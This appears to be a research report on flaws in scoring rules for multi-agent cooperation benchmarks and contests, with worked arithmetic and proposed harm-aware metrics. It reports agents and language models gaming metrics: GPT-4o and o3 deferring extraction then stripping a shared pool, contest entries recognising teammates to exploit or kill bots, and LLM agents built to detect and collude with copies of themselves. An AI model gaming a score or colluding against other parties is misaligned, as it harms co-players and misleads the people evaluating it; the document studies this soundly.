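Sustainability can be higher when some players are excluded completely than when they are excluded after getting a few apples. Suppose four of eight players take over an orchard and harvest it evenly for 1,000 steps, so that each has a $t_i$ of about 500. If the other four get a few apples around step 50 before they are shut out, S is (4 × 500 + 4 × 50) / 8 = 275. If they are shut out from the start, they never receive a reward and their $t_i$ has no value. A tester who leaves them out of the average gets an S of 500, the same as for eight players who share the orchard evenly.

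Players can also get a high S without harvesting carefully. If they wait 900 steps and then strip the map, S is about 950, far above the 500 for steady harvesting. GPT-4o and o3 behaved a little like this in some of the longest-surviving runs of Borah's simulation. As "king", with no limit on withdrawals, they took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. This keeps the pool alive for almost the whole game, so survival time shows little about how much the king takes at the end.

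A high value for peace may mean that weaker players have given up. In the 2017 experiment with one armed player, the others could learn to stay away from its territory. The armed player would then rarely have to fire, and peace would approach its maximum of 12 even though the others were still shut out. But peace falls when players use their beams to drive off an invader, because the formula counts a player who is sitting out the same way whether the shot that hit it was an attack or a defence.

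A high total can also go mostly to one player. In Wei and colleagues' Clean Up experiment, agents trained on the mean of both rewards scored higher than selfish agents on efficiency (0.18 versus 0.12) but much lower on equality (0.06 versus 0.34). One player cleaned and the other ate almost all the apples. This division of labour may be reasonable for two robots with the same owner, but less so if the players represent different people.

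Efficiency may not measure welfare when researchers adapt the formula from another game. In SovSim, an agent gets 1 point for every $3 it withdraws, plus a quarter of the amount left in the pool. Leaving $3 in the pool therefore gives the group 3 points in that round, while withdrawing it gives only 1, so the group does best by withdrawing nothing. But the efficiency formula, adapted from GovSim, measures withdrawals and reaches its maximum at $60 per round. Without a powerful agent, GPT-5's groups had a perfect efficiency of 1.00 and a total payoff of 925, while GPT-4o's groups had an efficiency of 0.81 and a higher total payoff of 1,052.

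### Negative returns and group size

The equality formula divides by the group's total return, so it works properly only when returns are positive. Suppose two players in Harvest eat 60 and 20 apples, and the first player fines the second once. Their returns are then 59 and −30, and E is −0.53. If the first player fines the second again, the returns are 58 and −80. The total is now negative, and E rises to 4.14 even though the gap between the players has grown. In a zero-sum game the total is always zero, so E is undefined.

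Wei and colleagues report that all their methods produced negative returns in Clean Up early in training, because agents acting at random often fined each other. Their training reward treats positive and negative returns separately, but their equality metric does not. Adding a constant to every return doesn't solve the problem, because it changes E. For example, returns of 10 and 20 give an E of 0.83, but adding 100 to each raises it to 0.98. When returns can be negative, it is safer to report the lowest return and the gap between returns in points.

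Group size causes another distortion. If one player earns everything, the 2017 formula gives E = 1/N, not 0. The lowest possible value with non-negative returns is therefore 0.5 for two players, 0.2 for five and 0.125 for eight. Wei and colleagues corrected this by replacing 2N in the denominator with 2(N − 1), which gives 0 for a sole earner in a group of any size. To convert an old value $E$ into a corrected one $E'$, one can use

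$$E' = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}(1 - E).$$

For the free riders in the public-good example, the new formula lowers equality only slightly, from 0.925 to 0.914. The difference is much larger in small groups. The equality between Wei and colleagues' cleaner and eater is 0.06, but it would have been 0.53 under the old formula. GovSim and SovSim use the old formula, so their lowest possible equality is 0.2 with five agents and 0.25 with four.

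The correction especially matters when testers compare focal players with bots, because the two groups usually differ in size. If one player in each group takes everything, the old formula gives 0.5 for a focal pair and 0.17 for six bots, as if the focal players shared more fairly. For a lone visitor, the old formula gives 1 whenever the visitor's return is positive, and the corrected formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

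## What the contest rankings rewarded

Contestants have a reason to look for any gap between what a score measures and what the organisers want, so contests test a scoring rule harder than most experiments do.

### A team in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

The book *The Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* covers competitions held in July 2004 and April 2005 to recreate Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every program played every other program, and the one with the highest total score won. Under two new rules, moves sometimes went wrong by chance, and researchers could enter more than one program.

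A team from Southampton won in 2004. Team member Nick Jennings explained that its programs could "recognise and collude with one another" despite the errors (University of Southampton, 2004). *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves and checked whether its opponent's moves matched the team's code. Ordinary team members then cooperated with each other and defected on programs outside the team. They also kept cooperating with one program, the leader, while it defected on them, so it got 5 points a round and they got nothing.

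A long opening leaves fewer rounds to profit from, but agents outside the team are more likely to match a short one by accident. In games of 200 rounds without errors, an opening of about seven moves worked best. But if one move in ten goes wrong, two teammates both complete a seven-move opening correctly only 23% of the time (0.9 to the power of 14). An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use for unreliable communication lines, raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72% with the same number of moves.

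Rogers and colleagues also ran test tournaments against 18 standard strategies. With one ordinary member, the leader averaged 2.34 points a round and the 18 outsiders 2.16. With four, the leader averaged 2.57 and the outsiders 2.04. The four ordinary members gave up their own chance of winning but still finished second to fifth, because they gained more from cooperating with each other than they lost to the leader.

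The sacrifice worked because the competition ranked individual programs. Melting Pot's focal score averages over the whole team, so a leader who gets 5 and a teammate who gets 0 would average 2.5, less than the 3 they would average by cooperating with each other. But a team can still raise its focal score by cooperating with teammates and defecting on strangers, as the earlier examples showed. After seeing teams do well, many more researchers entered them in 2005, and members of different teams took three of the top four places in the tournament without errors.

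### The 2023 contest and its ranking rule

DeepMind, MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation ran the Melting Pot contest as part of NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. Over 600 people in more than 100 teams took part. They had to supply agents for four games: Clean Up with 7 players, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix with 8, Territory: Rooms with 9 and Allelopathic Harvest with 16. In Allelopathic Harvest, players eat berries and can replant them in another colour. The most common colour ripens faster, so the group benefits from agreeing on one colour, but players have different favourites.

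*Melting Pot Contest* describes three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The 12 practice scenarios were a sample of the final 51, and teams could change their agents after seeing their practice scores. Nearly a quarter of the final test was therefore not completely new to the teams, although they never saw the code for its bots. Each team could enter up to three versions of its agents in the final, and only the best one counted.

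The final measured the focal score precisely. Each version played about 4,000 episodes, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top 12 teams hardly overlapped. If the ranking rewarded the wrong thing, more episodes would not have fixed that.

The organisers' informal definition of cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to reach its goals while also promoting social welfare, with many kinds of partners and in many environments. They define social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, bots included. But the quantity they used for ranking, before rescaling, is the average focal score over the scenarios:

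$$w(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}), \qquad CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S)\, dP(S).$$

Here $F$ is a team's entry, which supplies a focal population $F(\mathcal{M})$ for each substrate, $S$ is a scenario, and $P$ is the distribution the scenarios come from. Welfare, $w$, does not appear in the second formula. In the public-good example, two focal players who keep their points raise their score from 24 to 26 and lower welfare from 192 to 160.

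The organisers expected the tested agents' returns and the group's returns to agree, mainly because they had chosen scenarios in which an agent could serve both itself and the group. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, high returns would require cooperative behaviour, such as settling on arrangements with high welfare and punishing defectors. Agents also had to do well both as a majority and as a minority.

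They also assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, an assumption they stated only afterwards, in the contest report. This was a reasonable guess about ordinary self-play, but the contest also let developers write their agents' behaviour by hand.

### How the leading entries treated teammates and strangers

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes five of the leading entries. The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each game and used no learning.

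In Territory: Rooms, its agents begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing the claiming beam, which players can use to paint walls from a distance. If a neighbour doesn't perform the same routine, the agents treat it as a bot. Since an agent can typically see only four of the other eight players at the start, the rules also require any two players to fire the beam as a greeting when they first meet. After the opening, focal agents use the beam only for these greetings, so anyone who fires it more than eight times must be a bot.

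The agents then claim walls that are free or belong to bots. At step 70, or earlier if a bot comes in, they leave their own rooms and break through walls to reach more. When an agent can reach a bot, it tries to bring the bot within range of its weapon while staying out of the bot's range. It also tracks when the bot last fired, so that it can attack before the bot can fire again. The agent retreats if it is injured or has just fired.

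In Clean Up, the agents walk to the western wall and line up. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the rest become harvesters, which never clean. The wait uses at most 3.5% of a 1,000-step episode. One cleaner leaves the river to eat apples if it has seen at least two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other leaves if it has seen at least three. Both also leave when they have seen no dirt for 20 steps, and they go back to cleaning when they find no apples.

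In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contest's winning entry did not try to recognise anyone. Its agents preferred red ("defect") tokens and took green ones only if they couldn't see any red. Once they had two of either colour, they interacted with the nearest available player, who might be a teammate. This is close to defecting on everyone, which does badly in resident mode, where most partners are teammates. Of the eight entries that *Melting Pot Contest* analysed in detail, the winner was the weakest in this game.

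Of the other four teams, monkey_king also wrote its rules by hand, Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam trained agents with custom rewards, and rookie combined learning with hand-written rules.

| Team | Method | How agents recognise teammates | Behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Behaviour in Territory: Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Beam signals in Territory, line-up in Clean Up | Mostly defect, whoever the partner is | Take bots' walls and attack bots |
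| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Line-up in Clean Up | Cooperate, then switch to defecting after five defections | Guard their own room, later invade others |
| rookie | Learning plus hand-written rules | Painting pattern in Territory, change of colour in Allelopathic Harvest | Some always cooperate, others always defect but never start an interaction | Expand into other players' territory |
| Tess-v1 | Learning with custom rewards | None described | Trained to cooperate | Trained with rewards for claiming walls and removing players |
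| MeltingTeam | Learning with custom rewards | None described | Trained to cooperate with everyone | Trained with rewards for claiming walls and hitting players |

Two teams said they wanted to treat bots worse than teammates. MeltingTeam wrote that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal players and defect on the background population. It couldn't find a way to distinguish the two groups using only images, so it trained agents that were rewarded only for mutual cooperation. It had found that cooperating with everyone gave a higher focal score than defecting on everyone. Its entry was therefore more cooperative in this game than the team thought ideal.

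The team called rookie also wanted its agents to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to cooperate weakly with bots or defect against them. It couldn't tell its own agents from bots either, so it made each agent a pure cooperator or a pure defector from the start and stopped the defectors from initiating interactions, so that they wouldn't defect on each other. In Territory, its agents signaled to each other at the start by painting only the middle of the wall on each of the four sides, and looked for others doing the same.

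Rookie had planned a signal for Allelopathic Harvest as well. Once all the berries were the same colour, focal players would turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognise each other. But the developers had mixed up the codes for red and blue and didn't notice until the last day of the contest. The team says this is why Rookie did poorly in that game.

Some of these entries were more hostile to strangers than others. Monkey_king's agents practice ordinary reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They start by cooperating with everyone, including bots, and change only after repeated defections.

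### What happened to the bots

After the contest, the organisers compared focal and background returns for the top 12 teams. *Melting Pot Contest* reports that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, and that the problem was especially severe with hard-coded or rule-based agents. The organisers also watched videos of the agents. In one, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory. The paper presents this as coordination within a group that leads to antisocial behaviour.

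The low background returns are good evidence that the ranking did not select for agents that benefited everyone, but weaker evidence that the leading agents exploited the bots, since background returns can be low for several reasons.

Whether killing the lone bot was exploitation depends on how the bot behaved. In two of the public scenarios, focal players share Territory: Rooms with a single bot, which invades its neighbours in one and does nothing in the other. The report doesn't say which kind of bot was in the video, or whether it came from one of the new scenarios. If the bot was an aggressor, removing it was at least partly self-defence and may have saved walls that it would have destroyed. If it never claimed any walls, it would presumably have earned nothing, so even an unprovoked killing would not have lowered its return. Killing a peaceful bot that was claiming walls of its own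 would be the clearest case of exploitation.

A single policy can also both defend and attack. In Territory, monkey_king's agents paint their own room for the first 35 steps and then stand guard in the middle. If somebody starts breaking through a wall, the agent waits beside the hole and fires when the intruder comes in. From step 100, it also claims free walls next to its room. From step 200, it breaks into the room above if most of the walls there are unclaimed, attacks anybody inside and takes the room. A bot's total return for the episode doesn't show whether it did badly while invading or while being invaded.

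### Dividing the work

The line-up in Clean Up is partly a legitimate way to share the work. Somebody has to clean the river, and seven players all trying to clean it will waste time. Marlshmallows avoided Melting Pot's penalty for relying on fixed specialists by giving all its agents the same rules, under which position determines who cleans. Whichever policies the test draws, a focal group large enough to need cleaners will have them. The organisers wanted this kind of flexibility.

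The same tactic is harder to judge when it leaves the work to the bots. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a scenario in which the bots start cleaning if one focal player does. The focal agents line up to recognise each other, get the bots to start cleaning, and then eat apples all the time. The appendix calls this group coordination that is not necessarily antisocial.

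As a simplified example, suppose six focal players meet one such bot, one cleaner is enough, and the six players who aren't cleaning share 210 apples equally.

| Who cleans | Focal score | Return of the bot | Whole-population mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One focal player | 29.2 | 35 | 30 |
| The bot | 35 | 0 | 30 |
| All seven in turn | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Leaving the work to the bot raises the focal score by a fifth and leaves the bot with no apples, but the whole-population mean stays at 30. Equality over all seven players is also the same in the first two rows, because in both cases six players get 35 apples and one gets none. Compared with taking turns, the focal players gain apples that the bot would have had, but the bot is no worse off than in an orchard that nobody cleans, where it would also get none.

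The winning entry's conditions for leaving the river have a similar effect. Its agents go and eat when several bots are already cleaning. This may save wasted effort, but it also means that altruistic bots do the work for as long as they are willing. The conditions depend on how many others are in the water, regardless of whether those players ever get to eat.

### Three kinds of overfitting

*Melting Pot Contest* describes several of the problems as overfitting, which usually means that a system has learnt details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. This fits the organisers' suspicion that the final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended. The developers of the hand-written entry may have benefited from this similarity, because they could repeatedly check how their agents did in the public scenarios and adjust the rules.

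The report also finds that the top two teams did extremely well in a few games and badly in others, and suggests that they had overfitted to particular games. This is plausible, but uneven scores can have simpler causes. Rookie's mistake with the colours in Allelopathic Harvest was a bug, and the winner's low score in the Prisoner's Dilemma is consistent with a crude rule that nobody had refined.

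It is more misleading to call optimising the focal score overfitting. The agents that did so also scored well on scenarios they had never seen, so their tactics carried over. A signal between teammates, for example, works as well in a new scenario as in a familiar one. Testing on held-out scenarios shows whether agents can earn a high focal score with unfamiliar agents, but if that score leaves out harm to others, it does so in the new scenarios too.

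### What the plots leave open

The published plots compare the teams' average focal and background returns, overall and for each game. They show what the bots earned with each team, but not what the same bots would have earned with other partners that behaved acceptably, so it's unclear how much of a low return counts as harm.

The averages also mix different kinds of bots. A focal population lowers the background return if it stops supporting free riders in Clean Up or if it defects on unconditional cooperators, although most people would judge the two very differently. Territory has a limited number of walls, so a team that claims unowned walls faster than the bots do will lower the bots' return without attacking anyone.

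The plots also can't show that hand-written rules cause antisocial behaviour. They cover only 12 teams, which differed in much more than their method. Teams that write rules by hand may also be more determined to win, or more willing to study the scoring. An experiment would need to hold those things constant, for example by asking the same developers to build both kinds of agents.

### The organisers' three lessons

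The organisers concluded that hand-written agents were fitted more closely to the focal score than learned agents were, in a way they had not planned for. Banning hand-written agents would remove the simplest recognition signals, but developers of learning agents also choose what to reward, and those rewards can teach agents whom to attack. Tess-v1, which used reinforcement learning, gave its agents 1 point for killing another player in Territory and only 0.75 for capturing a wall. It also trained its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to kill players who planted any colour other than red.

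The organisers also concluded that they should have ranked teams within each game and made the scenarios more varied. More variety would make it harder to prepare for particular bots, but it would reduce the reward for exploitation only if more of the bots retaliated or withdrew their help.

The organisers also concluded that several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour than the focal score alone. This is the most direct remedy, but whether it works depends on which measures they add. In the Clean Up example, a team can shift all the work onto a bot without changing the total return or the equality of returns across all players. Like both Melting Pot papers, the organisers suggest background return as a secondary measure for future studies.

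### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

Many of the same organisers ran a successor in 2024, and a paper followed in December 2025. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, which controls what the model remembers and which questions it must answer before acting.

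The agents write the actions they attempt, and another program, the Game Master, decides what happens and calculates the scores. There were five types of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages forming an alliance against raiders, and contestants playing small social dilemmas on a reality show. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. The final used 14 held-out scenarios.

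The Concordia paper describes an ideal score that depends on how many of the players in a scenario follow jointly cooperative strategies, which would give an agent credit for getting others to cooperate. The contest instead used the focal agents' individual returns. The organisers justified this much as they had in 2023. They had designed the situations so that an agent would need to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself, and they expected that defecting would usually lower both social welfare and the defector's own score. They also acknowledged that the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

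The main ranking used Elo ratings. The published tables and the description of the method both rely on them, although one passage of the paper says that average returns decided the final ranking. The five best entries and a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent then played a second round. The paper also ranks the agents by several voting methods. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats in one-to-one comparisons. Ranked Pairs accepts the clearest of these victories first and ignores any later one that would create a cycle.

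| Agent | First round: Elo rank | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Second round: Elo rating | Second round: Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1561 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1538 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 1476 | 4 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 | 14 | 1459 | 5 |
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 1433 | 6 |

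Megamind came first in the first round and last in the second, behind a baseline that it had beaten by 111 rating points. Three voting methods put it fourth in the second round, so it may not have done quite as badly as its Elo rank suggests. All the methods agree on the top three in the second round but not in the first, even though the paper claims that the same three agents consistently ranked highest. The winner's first-round rank ranges from second to thirteenth, depending on the method.

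The order may have changed partly because the agents had different partners in the two rounds. In the first round they met bots that the organisers had designed, and in the second they met each other. Megamind tried to choose the best personality to counter each opponent. This may have worked better on the organisers' bots than on other strong entries, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

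Scores were low overall, averaging 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than the rational agent. Agents did worse when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the public scenarios, which suggests ordinary overfitting. Since every agent used the same small, now old model, the scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

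Some developers again designed agents to recognise their own kind. Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy when it found them, and Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself to cooperate with. In the first round, Sherlock came 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th out of 26, both below the rational agent. Recognition brought no obvious advantage here, perhaps because such a small model was bad at carrying out any plan. The winning agent's developers said it looked for common ground with others while still considering its own expected profit.

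The paper doesn't report how the agents affected their co-players' returns, which matters in a game such as haggling. Suppose a piece of fruit costs the seller 1 coin and is worth 5 coins to the buyer. A seller who always agrees on a price of 3 earns 2 coins per meeting, and so does the buyer. A seller who demands 4.5 and sells in only 60% of meetings earns 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 coins on average and leaves the buyer with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The tougher seller gets the higher focal score, although the two sides together earn 2.4 coins instead of 4.

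A language model read the agents' records and graded them from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, which is the closest the paper comes to assessing how agents treated others. Agents with better ratings tended to have higher returns. But the model may have rated an agent more favourably after reading that its negotiations had gone well, and a polite negotiator can still leave the other side with very little. Some participants complained in a survey that the Elo scores didn't always match their intuitions about cooperation. The Game Master calculated scores for the co-players too, so the organisers could probably have checked how much of each agent's return came at a partner's expense.

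## Measuring the effect on the background players

The simplest way to measure how tested agents affect the bots is to record the bots' returns. The background return, B, comes from the same episodes as the focal score, so testers need no extra runs. Leibo et al. and Agapiou et al. recommend B as a secondary measure because agents' effect on bots may indicate how they would affect people. They also propose measuring equality among the bots, to check whether a few bear most of the harm or get most of the benefit.

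### What the bots earned in 2021

Leibo and colleagues tried both measures on the agents from their 2021 experiments. They left out zero-sum games, where the focal players can only win what the bots lose, and resident mode, where the small number of bots gives a small sample. More episodes would have solved this for the mean return, but equality means little when there are only one or two bots. Leaving out resident mode matters because a focal majority can gang up on the few bots there. Two focal players did this in the contest video, where they kill the only bot.

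On average, bots earned more alongside agents trained on shared rewards than alongside agents trained with the same algorithm on their own rewards, except in the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games. The agents trained on shared rewards had learnt these games badly, probably because of the "lazy agent" problem, and they made poor partners. Bots can therefore earn little even when nobody exploits them, because the focal players are incompetent.

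In Chicken, agents trained on shared rewards greatly increased the bots' mean return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this happened because the agents gave the bots more cooperators to work with or exploit, but not every bot found one. For example, suppose six bots earn 4 points each from one another. Two agents that always play dove then join, and four of the bots gain 5 points each from meeting them. The bots' mean return rises from 4 to 7.3, while equality among them falls from 1 to 0.85, even though no bot earns less than before.

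The equality measure counts negative returns as zero. This avoids the strange values that the Gini formula produces with negative returns, but it hides losses. Bots with returns of 10, 10 and −50 get the same equality score as bots with returns of 10, 10 and 0.

Leibo and colleagues rescaled the background returns in the same way as the focal scores, so one agent still scores 1 even if all the agents exploit the background players.

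### Choosing a reference case

Raw background returns are also hard to interpret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with three focal players and five bots, cooperating bots earn 12 each when the focal players defect on them, while defecting bots earn 7 each when the focal players defect in return. The bots that the focal players exploited therefore have the higher return.

To measure harm, a tester needs to know what the same bots would have earned with somebody else in the focal places. Call this the reference return, $B_{\text{ref}}$. Harm is then the shortfall from it:

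$$\text{harm} = \max(0,\; B_{\text{ref}} - B).$$

The result depends heavily on who fills the focal places in the reference case. The table shows four possibilities for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the harm each implies when the focal players defect against all the bots.

| Who fills the three focal places | Reference return of cooperating bots | Harm from defecting on them | Reference return of defecting bots | Harm from defecting on them |
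|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bots of the same kind | 21 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Nobody | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Players who act at random | 16.5 | 4.5 | 13 | 6 |
| Players who always cooperate | 21 | 9 | 19 | 12 |

If the reference case leaves the focal players' places empty, exploiting cooperators appears harmless, because the five bots earn 12 each from one another whether the focal players exploit them or stay away. If random players fill the places, the focal players appear to do more harm by refusing to cooperate with defectors than by exploiting cooperators. The results match intuition for both cooperators and defectors only if more bots of the same kind fill the places. The figures then measure how much better the bots would have done among themselves.

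An empty place is a more sensible reference when the other players could have opted out. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models play consumers and expert sellers, who can overcharge or provide too little treatment. When self-interested sellers faced the same consumers for 16 rounds, the consumers' total income was well below the $102 benchmark for staying out of the market. Yet total welfare was much higher than in the one-round version because the sellers profited, so reporting only the total would have hidden the consumers' loss.

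*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for people whose preferences help train an AI system. It measures one person's effect on another by comparing the system trained on everyone's data with the system trained without the first person's data. This adapts an idea from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to set the rules of auctions and other institutions.

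### Replacing one company in a market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent experiment to a test with a reference case. Eight language models each run a company in a shared market for 500 simulated days, setting prices, buying stock and paying for advertising and research. The researchers then rerun the market with one model replaced by a fixed set of rules called Rule CEO, while the other seven models keep their companies and can adapt to the replacement. They do this for each model, under three settings of the market's random events.

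Subtracting the results with Rule CEO from the results with the model gives the model's own gain and its effect on each rival. These changes add up to the change in the whole market's return. The table shows the average results for five of the eight models, in thousands of dollars. Some sums are slightly off because of rounding.

| Model | Own gain over Rule CEO | Total effect on the seven rivals | Change in the whole market |
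|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +23 | +134 | +157 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −55 | −518 | −573 |

Astra and Sol gained similar amounts for themselves but had opposite effects on their rivals. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro also had opposite effects on their rivals, though both did worse than Rule CEO by about the same amount. Ranking the models by their own returns doesn't show these differences. Yan and colleagues still rank them only that way and report the other effects separately.

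The estimates are rough. Sol reduced the market's total return in only two of the three settings. Yan and colleagues also estimated each model's effect on each rival, which gives 56 pairs. They ran the three settings once each and repeated one of them twice, and only four of the 56 effects had an average over the five runs that was larger than their standard deviation. The effects on the market's total return were less sensitive to the choice of reference. When Yan and colleagues replaced Rule CEO with a company that never changed its initial policies, seven of the eight market effects kept the same sign, although they checked this in only one setting.

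A rival's loss is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing in a market than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A company that sells better products at lower prices takes customers from its rivals, and this is how competition should work. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their returns exclude consumers' welfare. A model that reduces its rivals' profits by cutting prices could therefore benefit society as a whole.

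### Weighting the two returns

Suppose a benchmark needs one number to rank agents. The simplest option is a weighted average of the focal score F and the background return B,

$$V = (1 - w)F + wB,$$

with a weight w between 0 and 1. The focal score sets w to 0, and the whole-population mean sets it to the bots' share of the places, which is 5/8 in this example.

When the bots cooperate, focal players who cooperate with everyone get a V of 21, whatever the weight. Those who cooperate only with their own kind get 31 − 19w. Cooperating with everyone therefore comes first only if

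$$21 > 31 - 19w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > \tfrac{10}{19} \approx 0.53.$$

When the bots defect, cooperating with everyone gets 6 + 13w and cooperating only with one's own kind gets 11 − 4w. For the weighted score to favour players who don't let the bots exploit them, it must satisfy

$$11 - 4w > 6 + 13w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < \tfrac{5}{17} \approx 0.29.$$

No weight satisfies both conditions. The next table shows the better of these two behaviours at three weights. Defecting on everyone never comes first.

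| Weight on the bots | Best behaviour if the bots cooperate | Best behaviour if the bots defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cooperate only with own kind (27.2 to 21) | Cooperate only with own kind (10.2 to 8.6) |
| 0.4 | Cooperate only with own kind (23.4 to 21) | Cooperate with everyone (11.2 to 9.4) |
| 0.6 | Cooperate with everyone (21 to 19.6) | Cooperate with everyone (13.8 to 8.6) |

The weight of 0.4 gives the wrong result in both cases, because it rewards focal players for letting defectors exploit them and for exploiting cooperators.

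Any score that weights the bots' points heavily enough to discourage defecting on cooperators also rewards cooperating with defectors. A focal player who defects on a cooperating bot gains 2 points and the bot loses 3, so defecting lowers the score only if a bot's point counts for more than 2/3 of a focal player's point. A focal player who cooperates with a defecting bot loses 1 point and the bot gains 4, so cooperating raises the score whenever a bot's point counts for more than 1/4 of a focal player's.

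With other payoffs, a suitable weight can exist. If exploiting a cooperator gave 4 points and mutual defection gave 2, any weight between 1/3 and 1 would work. In Melting Pot's 2021 version, exploiting a cooperator gives 4 points and mutual defection gives 1, so both limits are exactly 1/3 and no weight works. Cooperating in that version reduces the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does, so a score that only counts points at a fixed rate cannot treat cooperators and defectors differently.

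One alternative is to score the worse-off group. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) judges outcomes in two-player games in three ways: by the sum of the players' payoffs, their product and the smaller of the two. The same outcomes score best on all three measures in 90% of its scenarios, and the only exceptions are games of Chicken. The measures agree less when the bots' behaviour is fixed. In the example with defecting bots, the product of the two groups' mean returns is highest when the focal players let the bots exploit them (6 × 19 = 114), but the smaller mean is highest when they don't (7 instead of 6). When the bots cooperate, the smaller mean is highest if the focal players cooperate too (21 instead of 12).

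Using the smaller mean requires no reference case, but it ignores the better-off group's returns. With defecting bots, it gives the same score to focal players who cooperate with one another and to those who defect on everyone. In a Territory scenario where the bots do nothing and earn nothing, every focal population scores 0.

### Requiring that the bots be no worse off

Another rule is to choose the population with the highest focal score among those that leave the bots with at least their reference return.

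In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reference case can fill the focal places with more bots of the same kind. Cooperating bots must then get at least 21, which happens only if the focal players cooperate with everyone. Defecting bots must get at least 7. All three behaviours achieve this, so the choice depends on the focal score, which is highest when the focal players cooperate only with one another. The rule selects the right behaviour in both cases, unlike the weighted average, because it penalises losses below the reference but gives no credit for gains above it.

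A single population can meet both standards by reciprocating over many rounds. Focal players who recognise one another and defect against all strangers pass when the bots defect but fail when the bots cooperate.

The tester must check each scenario separately. If the bots only had to average at least (21 + 7) / 2 = 14 over the two scenarios, a population that exploits cooperators and lets defectors exploit it would pass, because it leaves the bots with (12 + 19) / 2 = 15.5. It would also get a higher focal score, (31 + 6) / 2 = 18.5, than the population that behaves well in both scenarios, which gets 16. The same can happen within a scenario if focal players rob one bot and help the others, so the tester should also check the bots individually.

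By chance, a team that has no effect on the bots will still fall short of the measured reference about half the time, and over 51 scenarios it would almost certainly fail at least one. The tester therefore needs to allow a margin of error, or subtract a penalty for harm instead of disqualifying teams. In this example, the penalty must exceed 10/9 of a point for each point of harm to make cooperating with cooperating bots score higher than exploiting them. With a penalty of 2 per point, exploiting them scores 31 − 2 × 9 = 13, compared with 21 for cooperating. The best response to defecting bots doesn't change, because it causes no shortfall.

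Testers could also use the bots' returns to check the scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* proposes using only situations in which an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. A designer can test this by training an exploiter on a scenario. If the exploiter scores highly while the bots fall below their reference, the scenario doesn't qualify. The Prisoner's Dilemma with unconditional cooperators would fail this check. But if all such scenarios were removed, testers couldn't see whether an agent exploits others when it can do so without penalty.

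### Where this rule fails

In zero-sum games, the rule excludes every winner. Two equally good teams of bots would average 0, so in the earlier King of the Hill scenario, the winning V-MPO agents fail the condition and the losing A3C agents pass.

Scarce resources can have a similar effect without any fighting. Suppose a map has 80 apples that don't grow back. Eight equally fast bots would get 10 each. If two faster focal players replace two of the bots and collect 15 each, the remaining six bots average 8.3. The focal players fail the condition even though they attacked no one and wasted nothing. When the total is fixed, no focal population can collect more than the bots it replaced without failing the condition. If the focal players could make the apples grow back faster, as in Commons Harvest, they could raise their own returns and still leave the bots as well off as before.

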